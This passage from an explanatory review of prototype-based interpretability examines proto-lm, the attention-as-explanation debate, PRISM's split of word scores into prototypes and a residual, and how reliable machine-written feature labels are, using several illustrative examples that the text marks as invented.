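For each prototype, proto-lm displays the nearest training text of the same class, coloured with that text's own attention weights. Xie and colleagues call this projection, but they appear to display the text without moving the prototype's vector to it. Their formula only assigns a text to each prototype, and they measure the distances between prototypes and their displayed texts, which would all be zero if the vectors had moved. The distances were similar to ProtoTEx's.

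The accuracy of proto-lm was close to that of the same encoders without prototypes. On IMDB film reviews, for example, proto-lm with RoBERTa-large scored 95.8% and the plain model 95.6%. But proto-lm used many more prototypes than most of the models described so far. The researchers tried up to 1,400, and accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000.

### Testing prototypes instead of words

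Xie and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to prototypes. They ranked the prototypes by similarity to the input and set the class weights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% to zero, rather than deleting words. The output score for the predicted class generally fell further as they removed more of the top prototypes, and changed relatively little when they removed the least similar ones. So the highest-ranked prototypes drive the model's predictions. With 1,000 prototypes, however, even the top 1% is ten prototypes, and their user study showed participants five.

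This test has an advantage over deleting words because the encoder always reads ordinary text. But it provides no evidence about the coloured words, since the prototypes could pass even if the attention weights were uninformative.

Xie and colleagues also asked crowd workers to predict the model's output from its explanations. They used 50 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, and 50 questions from QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Three workers judged each example. The comparison included three methods that score the importance of individual input words:

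| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Prototypes from proto-lm | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The prototypes scored highest, but they beat LIME by only two or three points, which is a few answers if each score is based on about 150. The model was also very accurate on SST-2 (up to 97%), so a worker who judged a sentence's sentiment correctly would usually have predicted the model's output too. The random prototypes did worse than chance, which fits ProtoTEx's finding that irrelevant examples mislead people. The study doesn't separate the effect of the coloured words from that of the examples.

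### The dispute over attention

Proto-lm's colours rely on the idea that a word with a high attention weight was important to the prediction. Researchers have argued about this idea since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested it on LSTM classifiers with an attention layer on top, an arrangement much like proto-lm's.

They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction. One example is a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The model put most of its attention on "waste". Holding the rest of the model fixed, they searched for different attention weights that would give the same output, and found a set concentrated on "was". The model's output was 0.01, clearly negative, with both sets. Shuffling the original weights at random changed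 the output by a median of only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace found that, across their datasets, attention agreed only weakly with importance scores based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For a simpler model whose encoder didn't mix words together before the attention layer, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect the encoder causes the weak agreement because it can put information from any word into any position, so colouring the word at that position can be misleading.

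Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak agreement but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They made several objections:

- Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each review by hand, as it were, without training any model that would produce them. A trained model's weights come from parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network.
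- Several explanations of one prediction can be valid. Attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one.
- Some of the tasks didn't need attention at all. On a set of news stories, giving every word the same weight scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights, so shuffling the weights was never going to matter much.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether an LSTM's attention weights are arbitrary by giving them to a simple network that reads each word separately. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this network. On IMDB reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights on every word, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, and 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to attend to words differently from the LSTM. The second model's weights did just as well as the LSTM's on a task about anemia, but the IMDB result suggests that trained attention carries some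 information about which words matter.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention as an explanation when other methods exist specifically to score the importance of input words. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures, and concluded from experiments with people that it still didn't work as an explanation. The debate is unlikely to end soon, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023).

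Whether the attention a token receives shows how much it matters to a model was still an open question in 2026. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly shifted attention inside language models towards punctuation and words like "of" and "the", raising the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%. The models' ability to use earlier context stayed about the same in two cases, possibly got worse in a third and showed mixed effects in a fourth. They conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. However, they checked the shift in attention only over short distances, while the effects they were looking for were mostly over longer ones, so the test isn't conclusive.

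Basu and Chakraborty found that highlights based on attention beat random words by a wide margin for some models and tasks but did worse than random words for others. On short texts, attention highlights did better than highlights based on gradients. Whether attention explains a prediction therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so designers need to test their own models and tasks. A simple check for proto-lm would be to give every word the same weight and see whether the same prototypes still rank highest. If they do, the colours explain very little. Xie and colleagues don't report this check.

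### Combinations, word order and negation

Even accurate highlights score words one at a time, and meaning often depends on how words combine. Suppose a customer writes "The service was slow and the kitchen was slow", and the similarity to the slow-service prototype changes as follows (all numbers invented):

| Deleted | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| The first "slow" | 0.78 |
| The second "slow" | 0.77 |
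| "kitchen" | 0.72 |
| Both uses of "slow" | 0.40 |

Because "slow" appears twice, deleting one copy hardly affects the match. The deletion method would therefore remove "kitchen" first, although the match depends mostly on "slow". A later round would probably remove "slow", but might not, because the method tests deleting only one word at a time.

Colours also don't show how words relate to each other. "The waiter was rude, not the manager" and "The manager was rude, not the waiter" contain the same words, and a display could highlight "waiter" and "rude" in both. Readers can usually tell the sentences apart because highlighting, unlike masking, leaves every word visible, but they can't tell from the colours whether the model also distinguishes them.

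Negation is a particular problem for the deletion method, which looks only for words whose removal *lowers* the similarity. In the review "We never waited long for our drinks", the word "never" makes the text less similar to the slow-service prototype, so deleting it raises the similarity. The method would highlight "waited" and "long" but not "never". The similarity score might be correctly low, but the colours would suggest a complaint. Attention has a related weakness because its weights are always positive. A strong colour on "never" would show that its vector had a large influence, but not whether it moved the review closer to the prototype or further away.

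Designers could use a second colour for words whose deletion raises the similarity. This would take no extra computation, because the first round of the method already measures the similarity with each word removed in turn.

### Which prototype a colour refers to

A prediction usually depends on several prototypes, but a display may use only one set of highlights for the whole review. In the invented review "The soup was wonderful but we waited an hour for two coffees and left", one prototype might match the praise for the soup and another the slow service. If the display highlights "wonderful", "waited" and "hour" and shows the slow-service prototype beside the review, a user could easily think that "wonderful" contributed to that match.

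| Model | What the colours on the input refer to |
|---|---|
| Fanconi and colleagues | The most influential prototypes taken together (three in their test) |
| Proto-lm | No particular prototype, because the model sets the weights before comparing |
| BCM | One prototype for each feature |

*Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) explains that BCM can use several prototypes to account for a new case, but only one of them generates each feature. A BCM display could therefore avoid the confusion by giving each prototype its own colour and marking every ingredient with the colour of the prototype it came from.

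The deletion method could do something similar if designers ran it separately for each prototype. In the soup review, "wonderful" would then have one colour and "waited" and "hour" another. Some words would probably need both colours, since the encoder blends the soup and the wait into one vector. Running the method separately would also multiply the already heavy computation by the number of prototypes shown.

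## Word lists and written labels in language models

At each position in a text, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, as a possible next token, rather than choosing from a small set of classes. A prototype makes some next words more likely and others less likely, so designers can show it as a list of words.

A language model that copied the design of a classifier would have to learn a weight for every pairing of a prototype with a word. Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate in *PRISM*, an announcement from Guide Labs, that 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 words would need 100 million weights. Their model, also called PRISM, instead reuses the table of numbers that every language model already has for turning its final vector into word scores. In a version with about 1.6 billion parameters, 16,384 prototypes add 26 million parameters, or 1.7%.

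### How PRISM divides a prediction

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues set out the full method in *Prototype Language Models*. An ordinary transformer reads the text so far and produces a hidden state *z*, the vector from which it predicts the next token. PRISM then does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between *z* and every prototype, and sets negative values to zero.
2. It keeps the *k* highest similarities, called activations, and sets the rest to zero. In the largest model, *k* is 32.
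3. It multiplies each remaining prototype vector *p* by its activation *a* and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of *z*.
4. It subtracts the copy from *z*. What is left over is the residual, *r*.
5. It multiplies each part by *W*, the table that turns a vector into one score per word.

The word scores are therefore a sum of separate contributions:

word scores = Wz = Wr + a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + … + aₖ(Wpₖ)

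This sum is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes miss. It would be exact even if the prototypes were random vectors, so the equation alone doesn't make the parts meaningful. Whether they are meaningful depends on training, which penalises a large residual and uses two clustering losses like ProSeNet's to keep the prototypes and the hidden states of real tokens close together.

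Suppose that the slow-service prototype, (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), belongs to a language model in which only one prototype can be active. A review begins "We waited an hour for two coffees. The service was", and the hidden state at that point is (0.5, −0.2, 0.6). The cosine similarity is 0.80, so the copy is (0.72, −0.32, 0.16) and the residual is (−0.22, 0.12, 0.44). All these numbers are invented, and so are the rows of *W* below:

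| Possible next word | Row of *W* | Score from the prototype vector | Contribution (score × 0.80) | Contribution of the residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (4, −2, 1) | 4.6 | 3.68 | −0.68 | 3.00 |
| terrible | (2, −1, 4) | 3.0 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| friendly | (−1, 1, 2) | −0.9 | −0.72 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

The prototype favours "slow", but the residual makes "terrible" the model's first choice. The prototype also lowers the score of "friendly", so Ley and Adebayo's description of PRISM's explanations as positive evidence only is true of the activations but not of the scores for individual words.

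### Four views of one prototype

PRISM's designers can show a prototype in four ways:

- Its vocabulary signature, which is the list of scores *Wp*, usually cut to the highest few words. It is the same in every text.
- The training contexts nearest to it, which are the passages whose hidden states activate it most. Ley and Adebayo collect them in a single pass through the data and found that the similarities settled after about 1% of it.
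- Its contribution to the current prediction, which is the signature multiplied by the activation.
- A short label and description. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, writes these after reading the top words and summaries of the nearest contexts.

For prototype 8630 in the largest model, the top words include "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", and the label is "psychological concepts". Two of the nearest contexts end "aims to build a sense of" and "cultivates in each student a sense of". The label fits the words but omits the shared phrase "a sense of", which probably explains the list better than a psychological theme does.

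Other labels look too narrow. Prototype 11529 is labeled "Physics and Chemistry", but the third word on its list, close behind "physics" and "chemistry", is "economics", so the prototype may stand for academic subjects in general. A user who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect this.

The signature has a different weakness: it can't adapt to the text. The top word for a prototype labelled "year numbers" is "1945", followed by "1941". One of the prototype's contexts is a sentence about the Great Depression lasting until America entered World War II, which happened in 1941. A reader can tell from the prototype that a year is coming, but something else has to supply the right one.

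Many prototypes represent parts of words or grammar rather than a topic. Ley and Adebayo estimate that these two groups make up about 35% and 20% of the prototypes in the largest model, while only about 7% are medical or biological. A user who asks why the model wrote a particular word will often see a prototype for a common word ending or for what follows "the".

### A story about mending things

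The most detailed example in the paper comes from a model with 124 million parameters, which Ley and colleagues trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It has 1,024 prototypes, and 16 are active at a time. The prompt is "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and likely next words include "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". The display shows four of the active prototypes:

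| Prototype | What it seems to represent | Words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | A common phrase, "a little bit" | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Kinder or more abstract ways to mend something | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The table separates "bit" and "love", which a single list of probabilities would put side by side. The model favours "bit" because it often follows "a little", and "love" because it suits a story about putting things right. The table also shows that "help" has two sources.

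The walk-through doesn't name a prototype behind "glue", which is the most literal way to fix something broken. The other 12 active prototypes and the residual share one column called "Other", which doesn't show whether a prototype or the residual supported a word.

### Why PRISM doesn't use projection

Ley and colleagues chose not to project their prototypes onto single positions in the training data, because each position has only one observed next word, while a prototype stands for a distribution over many. Suppose that these invented contexts are the nearest to the slow-service prototype:

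| Training context | Word that came next |
|---|---|
| We waited forty minutes for our drinks. The service was | slow |
| Our starters took | forever |
| We sat there for an hour, still | waiting |

The three rows together suggest that the prototype represents remarks about delay, whatever the wording, although the first row alone would suggest that it represents the word "slow".

This is a better argument against the display than against moving the vector. A hidden state from a single position also produces scores for the whole vocabulary, so a projected prototype would still have a varied word list. Designers of classifiers can restrict the search to texts of the right class, but next-word prediction has no equally natural restriction. Ley and colleagues leave other forms of projection for future work, so nobody knows how much accuracy PRISM would lose through projection.

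### Checking that prototypes stay near real text

Ley and colleagues measure how close the prototypes are to real text instead of projecting them. Their measure, coverage, is the average of each prototype's highest activation over a long stream of text that the model did not train on. A coverage of 1 would mean that every prototype points in exactly the same direction as the hidden state of some real token.

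| Training of the TinyStories model | Prediction loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering losses | 1.2435 | 0.179 |
| Standard clustering losses | 1.2513 | 0.987 |

A lower loss means better predictions. These two losses correspond to a typical probability of 28.8% and 28.6% for the correct next token, so keeping the prototypes near real text barely worsens predictions here. Performance drops more in some of the bigger models, whose average scores on standard tests range from slightly above those of ordinary models of the same size to 2.35 percentage points below.

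Coverage is a limited check on the display because it counts only the token nearest to each prototype, so a prototype with one close neighbour and no others would score well. The formula also seems to use activations after only the top 16 are kept, in which case a prototype that is never in the top 16 counts as zero. The figure of 0.179 could then reflect unused prototypes as well as prototypes far from any token.

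The word lists change along with the coverage. Ley and colleagues give the example of a story in which someone made "a big, yummy cake" for a friend's birthday. These are the top words of the prototype that contributed most to "cake":

| Clustering losses | Top words |
|---|---|
| None | tiger, gorilla, child, cat, dancer |
| Standard | cake, pastry, cakes, batter, dessert |

Both models can predict "cake", but only the second gives a reader a plausible reason for the prediction. The paper also measures where the actual next word ranks on the word lists of the prototypes that supported it. The average rank improved from 198 to 6 for "cake", and from 61.6 to 15.4 over the whole test.

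### Clearer lists and a larger residual

Allowing fewer active prototypes also sharpens the lists. In a story about a dragon, the leading prototype's words were "story", "bird" and "and" when 16 prototypes were active, but "dragon", "knight" and "king" when only eight were. But with fewer prototypes, the residual has to do more of the work. Ley and colleagues measured this by removing it and recording how much the prediction loss rose:

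| Active prototypes | Loss with the residual | Rank of the next word on the lists | Rise in loss without the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2528 | 5.3 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 1.2513 | 15.4 | 0.636 |
| 32 | 1.2502 | 44.3 | 0.364 |
| 64 | 1.2462 | 43.1 | 0.196 |

With the standard 16, removing the residual lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 29% to 15%. Removing the prototypes instead has a much larger effect, raising the loss by 8.076. But the residual has no word list, label or training contexts of its own, and the models with the clearest displays depend on it most. A designer who chose among these models only by how readable their prototypes are would therefore pick the one with the most left unexplained.

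Averages also hide individual predictions that the residual determines, as in the invented example of "terrible" and "slow". PRISM can calculate the residual's contribution for every prediction, so a display could show it next to the prototypes. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a separate method for already trained models, also splits a word's score into parts and a residual, but it withholds the explanation when the parts don't reproduce the score well enough.

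### What else the word lists hide

Some of PRISM's medium-sized models keep 256 prototypes active at each token, which is too many word lists for a user to read. The displays therefore usually show only a few, but the others still affect the prediction.

The lists also don't show what happens before the final layer. PRISM's prototypes compare hidden states at the end of the network, after the transformer has combined the words of the text. In the review about two coffees, the slow-service prototype might be active because the customer mentioned waiting an hour, or only because "The service was" is often followed by a complaint. Its signature would be the same in both cases. The nearest training contexts don't distinguish the two cases either, since they only show which other texts ended in a similar state. Ley and colleagues suggest adding prototypes to earlier layers for this reason.

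An experiment by Ley and colleagues with sexual content shows both the value of the lists and the risk of relying on them. They searched the signatures for sexual keywords, flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes and reduced the scores these contributed as the model wrote. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the rating for writing quality hardly changed. This is good evidence that the prototypes influence what the model writes. But Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the search also caught prototypes for general language about gender. One example matched words such as "woman", "girl", "male" and "female". Suppressing it would affect much more than sexual content, but a keyword search flags it along with the others.

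### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Most language models in use have no prototypes, so adding them after training would be convenient. Ley and colleagues tried this with an ordinary TinyStories model. They froze the main network and trained a new prototype layer on top of it, along with the word-scoring table and, in some runs, a small adapter that adjusts the hidden states.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Support for the correct word that comes through prototypes |
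|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes added later, highest coverage | 1.249 | 0.473 | 72% |
| PRISM trained from the start | 1.251 | 0.987 | 94% |

Predictions were equally good, but the prototypes added later were much further from real tokens. Their word lists would still be exact, because a signature depends only on the prototype and *W*. The training contexts beside them would match less closely, and a label based on those contexts would probably be less accurate. Ley and colleagues conclude that the main network has to learn together with its prototypes. They didn't retrain the whole network after adding the prototypes, though doing so might have brought the prototypes somewhat closer to real tokens.

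### Prototypes inside every layer

Unlike PRISM, the language model in *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes in place of attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. Every layer has 32 prototypes, and each one controls a channel. A token writes information into the channels whose prototypes its vector resembles, and later tokens read from the channels that match them.

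These prototypes have no direct effect on the next word, so the researchers described them by the text that activates them. For each prototype, they collected the ten sequences that activated it most and marked the strongest words. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, then named the main theme and scored the result. The researchers ran the same procedure on an ordinary transformer, including features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a trained model's vectors into a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

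| What GPT-5.1 judged | How clearly the main theme stands out (1–10) | How many of the sequences contain it (1–10) | Separate themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, best selection | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Baseline for comparison | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

The prototypes had the best scores, but GPT-5.1 found almost four unrelated themes for the average prototype, so a label that names only the main theme leaves out the rest. GPT-5.1 both wrote and scored the themes. The table therefore reports GPT-5.1's ratings of how coherent the examples are, and doesn't test whether a theme would predict when a prototype is active.

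There is some separate evidence for a few of the labels. When Yordanov and colleagues disabled a prototype associated with women, the probability of the word "women" fell by up to 16.60%, and by about 3% on average. Disabling a prototype associated with men raised the probability of "women" by up to 16.95%. They still advise treating labels as approximations, because some prototypes have several meanings.

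### How accurate machine-written labels are

Ley and colleagues describe PRISM's labels as "lightweight, human-readable summaries of surface behavior" and use them mainly to navigate the 16,384 prototypes. They don't appear to have tested the labels' accuracy. Like the names "Cleanliness" and "Service" in ProtoSurE's hotel example, a label looks more authoritative than a word list. It is also the view a hurried user is most likely to read.

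The best evidence on how accurate the labels are comes from sparse autoencoder features, which researchers label in much the same way. It may not apply completely to PRISM's prototypes, because training keeps them close to real tokens but doesn't do this for autoencoder features.

Labels can go wrong because they are based on only part of the evidence. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the usual methods into those that start from the texts that activate a feature and those that start from the words the feature makes more likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared the two for 100 features. The descriptions were similar in only 41% of cases, and in another 46%, combining them gave a broader or more accurate description. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both kinds of test, so poor labels can't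 explain the disagreement. PRISM's labeller is given both the words and the contexts, which is probably the right choice.

A label can also fit one example and still be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that was active on the word "growing". Its machine-written label described verbs for the passage of time in the first person, which fit the use of "growing" in that text. But the texts that activated the feature most strongly suggested that it responded to verbs applied to parts of the body.

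One reason for such errors is that a language model usually writes the label in a single attempt, as Claude does for PRISM. *SAGE* (2025) criticises this practice because the labels often go untested and fail to capture features with several meanings. It proposes having a language model write several explanations, test them on new texts and revise them. Using more features doesn't solve the problem. *FADE* (2025) found that descriptions matched the features of a larger autoencoder no better than those of a smaller one, and suggests that finer distinctions are harder to put into words. PRISM's designers may face the same difficulty as they add prototypes to make the word lists more specific.

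Researchers can test a label in several ways. In a detection test, a language model reads the label and predicts which texts activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, like the one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers mark individual words and the model judges whether the label fits them. If the label is about a position in American football, a mark on "tight end" is correct and a mark on "about" is not.

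van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how repeatable such scores are, using autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Average detection scores for the Pythia features ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels therefore contained useful information, but far from enough to identify the right texts reliably.

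The scores of individual labels were much less stable than the averages. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation reflected lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that the scores are perfectly repeatable, and they treat anything under 0.5 as poor:

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
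|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| The random sample of example texts | 0.178 | 0.071 | 0.349 | 0.162 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.295 | 0.129 |
| The wording of the label | 0.824 | 0.926 | 0.240 | 0.267 |

Low values in the first row may partly reflect real differences, since a feature can work differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. That explanation doesn't apply to the second row, where drawing other examples from the same collection changed which labels scored well. Under detection, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict, or less. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that they studied whether the scores are consistent, not whether the labels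 are true, but inconsistent scores can't establish that a particular label is true.

A designer who wants to label the slow-service prototype should therefore test more than one label on more than one sample of texts. With invented detection scores, the result might look like this:

| Label | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow service | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
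| Complaints that follow a long wait | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A designer who stopped after the first sample would choose "Slow service", although the longer label does better on average and varies less.
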